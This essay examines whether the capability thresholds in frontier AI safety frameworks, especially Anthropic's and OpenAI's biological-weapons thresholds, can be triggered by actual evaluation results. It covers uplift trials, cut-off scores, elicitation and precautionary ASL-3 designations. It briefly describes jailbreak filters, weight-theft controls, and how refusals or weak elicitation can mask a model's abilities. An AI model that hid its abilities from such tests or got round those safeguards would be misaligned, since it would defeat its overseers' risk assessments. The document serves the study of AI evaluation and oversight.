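# Whether frontier AI capability thresholds can be triggered by real evaluation results

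## What a capability threshold is and how a test result is meant to reach it

A capability threshold is a level of ability, usually in a dangerous field such as biological weapons or hacking, at which an AI company has said stronger safeguards must be in place. Companies publish these levels, and the safeguards each one requires, in safety frameworks. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. They cover "frontier" models, meaning the most capable of their day. The company tests a new model to find out whether it has reached a threshold. A threshold is useful only if testers could realistically get a result that would lead the company to declare the threshold crossed while there is still time for the safeguards to help.

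### The if-then idea and how it spread

Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by someone who helped develop the idea, gives the general form of the reasoning behind a framework: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are.

Part of the appeal was that people who disagree about AI could accept the same rule, because it would require safeguards soon if dangerous models arrived soon, and little beyond paying for tests if they never arrived. Early proponents knew that this depended on the tests. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) includes the condition "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!" METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and was then called ARC Evals, wanted each policy to answer five questions: which observations would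 show that a developer should stop scaling up, which protections contain the risk, how testers will catch early warnings, whether the developer is ready to pause, and how outsiders can tell whether any of this happens. It also worried that nobody might manage to build tests that catch real warnings without constant false alarms.

Anthropic (2023) put the first such policy into effect on 19 September 2023, with advice from ARC Evals and a week before METR's own explanation came out. Anthropic modelled its "AI safety levels" on the biosafety levels that the US government uses for laboratories handling dangerous organisms. It acknowledged that, unlike the pathogens at the top biosafety levels, the models that the higher AI levels describe did not yet exist. Anthropic defined the next level up and put off defining the later ones, an approach it called "building the airplane while flying it".

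OpenAI published a beta version of its framework before the end of that year, and Google DeepMind followed. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised frameworks of their own. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), they also agreed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. California and the European Union have since begun to require frameworks by law.

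By December 2025, twelve companies had published a frontier AI safety policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver. METR's online index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed another six that had signed the Seoul commitments, including Mistral and Zhipu, as having published none. The twelve policies are broadly similar. All describe safeguards for release, and eleven describe security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nine contain capability thresholds (Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA are the exceptions). The dangers covered most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The policies differ more in how they state a threshold: xAI and Magic rely on benchmark scores, while Microsoft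 prefers qualitative levels because they leave it more flexibility. The policies also change quickly. METR's comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but by July 2026 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by the large developers' industry association, adds that most frameworks involve two judgements. The company first asks whether the model has a dangerous ability, and a capability threshold is part of this judgement. Unless the company answers yes, it never reaches the second question, which is whether the model is acceptable to release or train further once safeguards are in place.

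### From a harm scenario to a test

A framework starts from a scenario of harm. The Carnegie primer describes someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, and no deep expertise, who uses an AI model in place of an expert adviser to make and release a chemical or biological weapon. Developers and outside specialists break such a scenario into steps and look for the ones that stop most people today.

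Mistakes at this stage carry through to everything after it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) gives an example: if experts decide that the hard part for an attacker is thinking up a novel biological threat, a model that does this badly will look safe, though it may help the attacker in ways that nobody tested. Scenarios also leave out some attackers. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) observes that thresholds for helping human hackers mostly concern unskilled ones. Frameworks generally do not discuss skilled and well-funded groups, who could do the most damage, so a model that helped only those groups might not cross any of these thresholds.

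The company then writes the threshold, usually in terms of uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. The Carnegie primer suggests a numerical threshold, a more than 10 percent chance that the would-be attacker succeeds. Companies more often write "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers must then judge for themselves how much uplift is too much.

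Companies interpret "without it" differently. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic, in the version of its policy that the Frontier Model Forum surveyed, used a baseline fixed in 2023. Microsoft and Meta compare theirs with whatever is available now, including other companies' AI models. If the baseline moves, each new model can add too little risk to cross the threshold while the total risk keeps rising, even if nobody makes a mistake. The Forum calls this "risk creep".

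The ideal experiment would give novices equipment and a model, ask them to produce and release a weapon, and compare them with a control group. Testers cannot run that experiment, so they use proxy evaluations, which are tests that stand in for the dangerous ability. The most realistic ones have novices do laboratory work on a harmless organism that poses similar difficulties. Simpler ones test a single skill that experts consider essential, or compare a new model's scores on standard questions with those of an older model already judged safe. Written questions take very little time to run, and simple tests of this kind were the most common when the Carnegie Endowment surveyed the field in 2024.

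Evaluations also become saturated once models score near the top. A saturated evaluation can no longer distinguish a stronger model from a weaker one, so it cannot detect a further rise in dangerous ability.

A low score can also mislead. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so a tester who simply asks may learn only how well the refusals work, not what the model can do. Elicitation is the effort to bring out the best a model can do, through better prompts, added tools or extra training. Some developers keep versions of their models with the refusals reduced. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic counted a dangerous ability as present if the company's best elicitation techniques could bring it out for less than 1 percent of the model's training cost. Weak elicitation is a particularly bad fault because the low score it produces looks the same as the score of a model that lacks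 the ability. A score can also be too high, if the model has memorised answers from its training data.

### From a score to a consequence

Someone must also set a cut-off, the score that a company treats as a sign that the model may have reached the threshold. Anthropic's first policy set the cut-off for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running, at 50 percent success across a list of tasks. For biological weapons, Anthropic gave a definition in words and wrote that its evaluations were still in development. Without a cut-off, a company can publish any score without having to act on it.

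Anthropic also set its tests to trigger early. It promised to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", roughly the computing power behind a model after allowing for better training methods. It aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, so that the tests would trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which the real danger was supposed to begin. A model that just missed the cut-off at one test would then have at most four times that compute at the next, leaving a factor of 1.5 before the danger point. But the sixfold buffer was only an aim, and it is hard to see how anyone could have measured the gap between passing a test and enabling a real weapon in units of compute. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, which are set below its real thresholds, are also meant to trigger early.

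Most cut-offs can only rule a threshold out. Testers pick a task that any dangerous model should be able to do. If a model fails it even after strong elicitation, the model very likely lacks the dangerous ability. If it succeeds, testers learn only that it can do one of the things the dangerous ability requires. Ruling a threshold in, by showing that the model has reached it, takes evidence much closer to the original scenario.

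METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a fill-in template for developers behind the leaders, separates these two purposes by asking for two sets of scores. If a model scores below the "early warning threshold", the developer is confident that it is not dangerous. The "hazardous capability indicator" is the developer's best estimate of the score a dangerous model would get. METR left the numbers for developers to fill in but listed some reference scores. On BioLP-Bench, a test about laboratory protocols, the average expert scored 38.4 percent, OpenAI's GPT-4o 20 percent and its later model o1 33 percent. A developer with an early warning threshold of 25 percent could have ruled out the danger for GPT-4o but not for o1. The benchmark could not establish what o1's score meant for a real attack.

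Anthropic (2026), explaining the third version of its policy, wrote that its pre-set capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. A large trial it supported, which involved real laboratory work, was also ambiguous, largely because such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. The Carnegie Endowment primer had warned in 2024 that it would probably never be possible to fully rule out a dangerous capability.

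A company that cannot show its model is below a capability threshold can make a precautionary designation, which means treating the model as if it had reached the threshold. Anthropic did this. The designation puts the safeguards in place, but Anthropic acknowledges that a company unsure of its own finding has a weak case for asking competitors and governments to act on it.

People decide whether a test result means that a threshold has been crossed. In 2023 Anthropic created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, with quarterly reports to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's governing bodies. Under METR's template, an outside organisation would share in the final decision. Whoever decides has considerable discretion. Under Anthropic's first policy, if a test triggered before the safeguards were ready, the company had to pause training and analyse the result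 more closely. If it concluded that the test had been too cautious, it would write a new one and continue. That is reasonable if the test was bad, but it means that even a clear cut-off did not bind the company by itself. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum still listed as an open question how much evidence is needed to establish that a threshold has been crossed.

The last element is the consequence of reaching the threshold. In 2023, Anthropic's level 3 required security strong enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the model's weights. It also barred release until experts had tried hard to get the model to help cause a catastrophe and failed. By contrast, Google DeepMind's 2024 framework did not specify which protections went with which level, as the Carnegie Endowment pointed out.

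The consequence can also come too late. Users keep finding better prompts and tools after a release, so some months later anyone may be able to use abilities that testers could not bring out at launch. Anthropic planned to stop supplying new customers and examine existing uses if a released model turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown. A company cannot do this once it has published a model's weights for anyone to download.

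### Precision and distance

Many of these failures occur because the threshold is imprecise or too distant. A threshold is imprecise if nobody can say in advance which result would count as crossing it, and distant if that result is clear but no model is likely to produce it for a long time. A threshold is reachable if a plausible result on a feasible test would lead the company to declare a crossing early enough to matter. This requires the threshold to be both precise enough and close enough, and any criteria for judging reachability have to treat the two separately.

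In a hypothetical trial, a company asks 200 novices to carry out a harmless stand-in for a weapons protocol. Half have only a search engine, and 5 of those 100 succeed. The other half also have the company's newest model, and 15 succeed.

Suppose a policy sets the threshold at "significant uplift", and a trial finds that access to the model raises people's success rate from 5% to 15%. One manager could call that significant and another could disagree without either misreading the policy. The model may well have reached the threshold, but the policy doesn't require anyone to conclude that from the trial result.

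Now suppose the threshold is 80 successes in 100. Whether a result meets it is then clear. But if each new model adds ten successes, the company will build six more without crossing the threshold, and novices using the sixth will be fifteen times as likely to succeed as those using only a search engine.

A threshold of 20 successes is clear and close, and the next model should cross it, but chance can still hide a crossing. If the current model's true success rate were already 20 in 100, a trial of this size would show 15 successes or fewer about one time in eight. If the company set its cut-off at 12 successes, it would miss such a model only about one time in eighty, but models whose true rate is well below 20 in 100 would sometimes reach the cut-off.

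## Anthropic's biological weapons threshold and Claude Opus 4

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic announced that it was releasing Claude Opus 4, then its most advanced model, under stricter safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3 (Crouse, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, 2025). It had released all its earlier models under the weaker ASL-2 safeguards. Anthropic had not found that Opus 4 needed the stricter safeguards, but applied them as a precaution because it could not show that the model was below its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also published many of the scores and cut-offs behind the decision, so outsiders can check how much the tests influenced it.

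### A vague threshold with a strict default

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from 14 May, set the threshold at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" create or obtain such weapons and deploy them. It gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic background. An appendix sets out a comparison between what these people could do with the model and what they could do with the online resources of 2023, assuming they had funding and up to a year but no initial specialist expertise.

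Anthropic conceded in a footnote that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for how much help is significant. It kept a confidential list of abilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards, and planned to share the list with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. The policy's two definitions also differ slightly. The main text has "create/obtain and deploy", while the appendix has "obtaining, producing, or deploying", so a model that helped only with production would meet the appendix's definition but arguably not the main text's.

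The policy made up for this vagueness with a strict default. To keep a new model under ASL-2, Anthropic had to make a case that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold. If the case wasn't good enough, the company would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". Anthropic had to map the likely routes to harm, provide strong test evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and show that testers with a realistic attacker's resources could not elicit them. It also had to forecast whether better training or elicitation would change the results before the next round of tests. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the case was good enough.

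This rule does not require proof that a model is dangerous. Anthropic expected "a substantial period" in which it could not rule out that its models had crossed the threshold, even though they would not be demonstrably close to it. A test result could therefore trigger the safeguards even if no feasible result could show that a model had crossed the threshold.

### Seven tests

Anthropic reported its tests in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released with it. A system card is a document a company publishes about a model's abilities and risks. Although the threshold names four kinds of weapon, all seven tests for it are biological. Anthropic ran no chemical tests itself. It left nuclear and radiological testing to the US National Nuclear Security Administration and does not publish the results. Where it could, Anthropic tested versions of the models with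 their refusals removed.

| Test | Cut-off | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial of planning a weapons acquisition | Uplift of 2.8× or less is acceptable; 5× or more is a significant added risk | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Three days of probing by biosecurity experts | None fixed | Substantially more risk in parts of the process | Some improvement, too little to increase harm |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 83% and 72% | 55% and 63.5% |
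| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Weapons knowledge questions | At least as good as experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Evading the screening of DNA orders | A viable design that evades several screening methods, for at least one pathogen | Not reached | Not reached |
| Four tasks from LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark | Human level on all four | Three of four | Approaching human level |

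The long virology tasks are the only ones in the list with a stated score for ruling in the capability. In these tasks, the model works as an agent, using tools over many steps to plan a workflow and write laboratory protocols. Claude Opus 4's best of five attempts at the first task scored 83 percent, above the ruling-in score. Anthropic did not conclude that the model had reached the threshold, and wrote only that the results on the two tasks increased its concern. That may well have been right, since the second score was 72 percent and writing a protocol is far short of making a weapon. But it means that a model can exceed a published ruling-in score without the company concluding that it has reached the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4 scored in the middle zone on both tasks, where Anthropic's rule was to evaluate further, and stayed under ASL-2.

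The Virology Capabilities Test, which combines text and images, could already no longer be used to rule out dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had declared it saturated after its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, beat the expert average. This was a loose use of the word, because models had passed the cut-off without coming near the top of the scale. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a third-party summary of a later system card, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48 percent and Claude Mythos Preview 57 percent, so the test could still tell a stronger model from a weaker one. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that most published multiple-choice tests of biological risk saturated quickly, but treats this one as an exception for the same reason.

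On the weapons knowledge questions, however, Claude Opus 4 did slightly worse than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had scored 18, though Anthropic put little trust in a test that depends on human graders. Both new models could either design DNA fragments that would assemble correctly or get fragments past a screening system, but neither could do both at once.

### The uplift trial

The test closest to the threshold's wording was a controlled trial with people. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 participants, hired through two contractors, up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed and could use its extended reasoning and research tools. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric covering the main steps. In July 2025, the Future of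 Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed such a trial for Anthropic but for none of the other six companies it examined.

The control group scored an average of 25% ± 13%, compared with 63% ± 13% for the group with Claude Opus 4 and 42% ± 11% for the group with Claude Sonnet 4. Dividing by the control group's score gives an uplift of 2.53× for Opus 4 and 1.70× for Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 3.7, regraded with the new rubric, had an uplift of 1.53×. Every participant's plan contained failures that the graders considered critical.

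Anthropic had concluded from its threat analysis that uplift of 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable and that uplift of 5× or more would add significant risk. Claude Opus 4's uplift was 2.53×, which is below the lower bound, but Anthropic judged it "sufficiently close" to that bound that it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

The arithmetic supports that caution. The group with Opus 4 scored 63 percent, and a score of 70 percent would have reached 2.8×. The control group's score matters even more, because it is the divisor. If its true value were 12 percent, the bottom of the stated range, the uplift would be more than 5×. If it were 38 percent, the uplift would be about 1.7×. A trial with fewer than a dozen people in each group could not reliably show whether a model was above or below 2.8×.

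No model could have reached the upper bound of 5×, because the control group scored 25 percent and even a perfect score would have been an uplift of only 4×. Anthropic offered an alternative, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two groups' scores, it was also impossible, since the largest possible difference was 0.75. If it means a score of 80 percent for the assisted group, a stronger model could have reached it. The bounds came from an analysis of real attacks, in which an unaided novice's chance of success is presumably far below 25 percent. Anthropic acknowledged that written plans are a much weaker proxy, because they leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence, and said it had carried over similar bounds to be conservative. The borrowed bound was conservative for ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold, but the trial was close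 to useless for showing that one had.

### Why "cannot rule out" decided the matter

Because the test scores were mixed and the uplift result was so uncertain, Anthropic could not make the case its policy required, and the default applied. The experts' reports also supported applying the default. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Claude Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested, although Deloitte's staff still saw errors that would have stopped many would-be attackers.

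The scores were only part of the cause, however. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that after launching Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had shown some improvement on the weapons tests, the company decided to put the stronger safeguards on its next top model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have them working before it needed them, and to start finding their faults. So when the results for Claude Opus 4 came in, acting on them took little extra effort. The case does not show whether an unexpected result would have delayed a launch for which the company had no safeguards ready.

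Claude Sonnet 4 went through the same tests as Claude Opus 4 in the same month, scored clearly lower on the uplift trial and the virology tasks, and stayed under ASL-2, though the uplift trial used an early and probably weaker version of it. The test results distinguished between the two models, and Opus 4's designation wasn't a blanket policy for new models.

### The safeguards, and a narrower security standard

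Most of the ASL-3 safeguards against misuse target "universal jailbreaks", ways of prompting that reliably bypass a model's protections on many dangerous questions. Anthropic reasoned that an attacker would need help with a long series of steps, so blocking single facts available elsewhere mattered less. The main new safeguard was a pair of language models that filter what users send and what Claude writes, stopping a narrow class of harmful answers as they appear. At first these filters covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also added slower monitoring of past conversations, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and a procedure for retraining the filters within days or weeks of a new jailbreak. Vetted organisations with a legitimate need could get exemptions.

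Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes more than a hundred security controls meant to protect the model's weights. One requires two people to authorise access to the weights. Another limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the weights are a very large file, copying them under this limit would take long enough that the company might notice the theft.

Anthropic kept the option of removing these safeguards if it later concluded that Claude Opus 4 had not reached the threshold, but they stayed in place. In February 2026 the company wrote that it had been improving them ever since, and its current policy commits it to keeping them at least as strong.

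Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect eight days before the announcement, made ASL-3 security easier to achieve. The previous version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that the company had to withstand. The new version excluded every "sophisticated" insider, defined as anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard still covers employees who neither have nor can request such access.

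Anthropic said that the weapons threshold concerns many people getting an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights. This explanation depends heavily on theft being unlikely, because one employee who leaked the weights could give everyone an unguarded model at once. The designation brought in stronger protections, but Anthropic had narrowed the scope of one of them just before it was due.

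### Trials in a real laboratory

Planning a weapon on paper is easier than making one, and the experts Anthropic surveyed disagreed about how much a lack of practical laboratory skill would hold someone back. Until 2026 there was little evidence on this question, and the public studies of novices doing hands-on work with AI help had ten participants or fewer, or covered only short tasks.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had minimal laboratory experience; 77 were randomly assigned to use AI models and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions, they worked alone on five tasks that together model the steps for building a virus from its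 genetic sequence. The target was a virus that laboratories use as a harmless carrier of genes. Participants received safety training but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous biology. Assessors judged success without knowing who was in which group.

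The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people did (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6 percent). With only nine successes, chance could easily account for the difference, and the data are compatible with AI access having any effect from a large reduction in success to a 2.6-fold increase.

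AI help looked more useful on smaller steps. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 percent in the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers split the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI help multiplies a novice's success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

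Even the top of that interval is below the 2.8× that Anthropic considered acceptable. In hindsight, models of Claude Opus 4's generation had probably not reached the threshold, at least for this route to a weapon. The comparison is rough because the trial covered only part of the path to an attack, and its participants were beginners at using the models too. Chat records show that they struggled with DNA assembly, for which the models often gave wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

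Computer-based tests have produced very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent across a set of biology benchmarks. Models made no clear difference on one long virology exercise, in which novices with and without model access all received the key scientific paper. Models may therefore help on such tests partly by finding the right source.

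A researcher who helped run the Active Site randomised controlled trial (RCT) drew lessons from it in METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). The result surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had predicted it, and several lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat. The trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as a good benchmark, but took a team of four more than a year. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out while the participants were at work. The researcher proposes running such trials about twice a year to calibrate the quick tests that companies use in between. This approach works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after release, so it would not help with models whose weights are published.

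A future trial of this design could reach Anthropic's upper bound of 5×. With 6.6 percent of the internet group succeeding, about a third of the AI group would have to succeed. Respondents to a survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated such a result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That estimate is far more useful for setting a cut-off than the phrase "significantly help", but no company has committed to act on any particular number from a trial like this.

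### The "zone of ambiguity"

On 24 February 2026, six days after Hong and colleagues published, Anthropic released a post introducing version 3.0 of its policy, a general restructuring. It used biological risk as its example of a "zone of ambiguity", in which its models had clearly approached a threshold but it could not tell whether they had passed it. Anthropic called the results of a laboratory trial ambiguous but did not name the trial.

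The admission was a setback for one of the policy's original purposes, using each threshold crossing to persuade governments and competitors to act too. Under the policy's default, Anthropic's own safeguards did not depend on a clear crossing.

METR's researcher called the Active Site trial "very informative". This is compatible with Anthropic's more pessimistic view of laboratory evidence, because the trial covered only the models of summer 2025. According to *RSP Evaluations*, the later Claude Mythos Preview scored 81 and 94 percent on the two long virology tasks, both above the line Anthropic had once set for ruling in. Yet the model still could not reliably design DNA that would both assemble and evade screening.

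Faster trials would remove only part of the ambiguity, because the current wording is no clearer than the old wording about how much help is significant. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) limits the threshold to chemical and biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages", but it keeps the words "significantly help" and "basic technical backgrounds". The ambiguity matters less in practice now that the company has promised to keep the ASL-3 safeguards, which leaves little for this threshold to trigger for its strongest models.

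### The threshold for novel weapons

In March 2025, Anthropic added a higher threshold for models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. This would include designing a new weapon, greatly speeding up existing work or lowering technical barriers. The company's working definition was a model that could bring a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class state programme.

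Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4 to be far below the higher threshold, on thinner evidence than it had for the lower one. One test asked unusual questions about engineering harmless organisms. Opus 4 averaged 45 percent and Claude Sonnet 3.7 averaged 41, both far above the 10 percent or so that the test's designers expected from human experts, but the test had no passing score. Anthropic did not treat the result as strong evidence for ruling out the threshold because it worried about a "frog-boiling effect", in which each model looks much like the last while the series as a whole crosses an important line. In a second set of tests, on computational biology, models scored clearly below the cutoff for ruling out the threshold on four of six tasks. Some of the higher scores came from looking up published answers. A single expert also spent two days questioning the models and concluded that Opus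 4 was unlikely to help specialists to a worrying degree.

On 26 May 2026 Anthropic revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern", according to its log of policy changes. A model now reaches the threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic has in mind a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, that would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. The team must be able to use the model to design and deploy a new weapon from start to finish. Footnotes suggest that "a small number" means hundreds, that "otherwise" means a world with only the AI models of 2023, and that the harm would be at least comparable to that of COVID-19.

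This wording is more specific than the 2025 version about who the attackers are and what the model must do for them. It is also harder to meet in one respect, because speeding up a weapons programme no longer counts unless the model can substitute for a specialist the attackers lack. In 2025 Anthropic expected to require ASL-4 safeguards, which it had not yet defined, once a model reached the threshold. It now plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. It lists security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers only as a recommendation for the whole industry.

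The results for Claude Mythos Preview suggest that it was approaching parts of this threshold but did not meet all of it. In a trial built around catastrophic scenarios, the judges found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. In a separate virology trial, people using the model made an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people using Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol. But on a test of relating biological sequences to their function, run with the company Dyno Therapeutics, *RSP Evaluations* reports that the model's average performance was above the 75th percentile of top US specialists in machine learning for biology. It was the first model to come close to the leading experts. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, which it covered in an October report (Anthropic, 2026).

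Matching specialists at one task is only weak evidence that a model could replace them across a whole weapons programme. A direct test would compare well-funded expert teams that have the model with similar teams that have a specialist, on a project nobody has done before. METR's researcher expects such trials to be substantially harder than the one at Active Site, because experts are harder to recruit than novices, success is harder to define when the research is new, and the work needs stricter oversight. The new wording gives testers a clearer idea of what to look for, but they have no cut-off and no trial that could show a model had reached the threshold.

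## OpenAI's biological thresholds and the scores set against them

Anthropic had no cut-off for some of its biological tests. OpenAI sets one for nearly every test it uses to judge a threshold, and in September 2026 it published ten of these cut-offs with GPT-6 Astra's scores. Readers can check whether the model scored above or below each cut-off, but it is harder to tell what OpenAI would have done if the scores had been different.

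### Two thresholds and their consequences

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) sets two biological thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, High, if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice, and compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021.

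A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the class that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention considers most dangerous. It also reaches the threshold if, when connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention.

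Before releasing a model rated High, OpenAI must have strong security and safeguards against misuse. If a model reached Critical, OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level, which it had not yet done. OpenAI therefore has little reason to avoid declaring a model High once the safeguards exist, but a strong reason to avoid declaring one Critical.

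"Meaningful" is no more exact than Anthropic's "significantly". OpenAI introduces numbers at the next step, when it chooses a cut-off in advance for each automated proxy evaluation, which it calls an "indicative threshold". The Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders, then reviews the results. It can decide that the model has crossed the capability threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive" such as a laboratory study or probing by outside experts. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations.

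### From ChatGPT agent to GPT-6 Astra

In April 2025 OpenAI still held that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, could not pose severe biological risks. On 17 July it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step research, and treated it as High. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* describes this as a precaution, because OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. Anthropic had made the same kind of precautionary designation for Claude Opus 4 two months earlier.

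The designation activated the safeguards that OpenAI's framework requires for High. A company can meet that requirement by training the model to refuse dangerous requests even under a jailbreak, by monitoring use and stopping people who get past the refusals, or by giving access only to people it trusts. OpenAI combines these methods in its later models.

GPT-5 came next, and OpenAI treated its main reasoning model as High "similarly to ChatGPT agent". By July 2026, OpenAI was treating all three GPT-5.6 models as High, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). The High designation no longer separated OpenAI's flagship from its budget model, whereas Anthropic's tests had separated Claude Opus 4 from the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, the safeguards had been running for more than a year, so a high score on the High tests would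 have changed very little.

### Four tests for High

OpenAI hypothesizes that a lack of laboratory skill is one of the main things stopping a novice, especially a lack of troubleshooting ability and the tacit knowledge people pick up at the bench. If a model can work out why an experiment failed as well as a good expert can, a novice can use it in place of the expert. OpenAI therefore based the cut-offs on experts' scores, as it explained in the system card for GPT-6 Astra.

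| Test | Where the cut-off comes from | Cut-off | GPT-6 Astra | With refusals counted as right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal virology troubleshooting | About the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 80th percentile of 19 PhD scientists | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Experts' most common answer to each question | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
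| TroubleshootingBench | 80th percentile of 12 PhD experts | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The virology test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Anthropic also used. It consists of 322 questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Each question presents a laboratory scenario and four to ten statements about it. An answer gets credit only if it includes every true statement and no false one, which helps explain the experts' low scores. OpenAI took the 78th-percentile expert's score, 30.8 percent, and rounded it up.

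Anthropic's cut-off, the experts' average, was nine points lower than OpenAI's, though the two companies have similar thresholds. A model scoring 25 percent would have passed Anthropic's cut-off but not OpenAI's. The leading models now score far above both, so the difference no longer matters for them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which checks company reports against a reporting standard called STREAM, finds that developers also report this test differently. OpenAI's report on its earlier model o3 fully or partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions.

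ProtocolQA Open-Ended has 108 questions. Each introduces a serious error into a common published protocol and describes the resulting problem in the laboratory, and the model has to explain how to fix it. TroubleshootingBench is similar but uses protocols that are not online. Scientists wrote down 52 procedures they had used themselves, changed several steps in any that came from a publication, and invented three subtle failures for every procedure.

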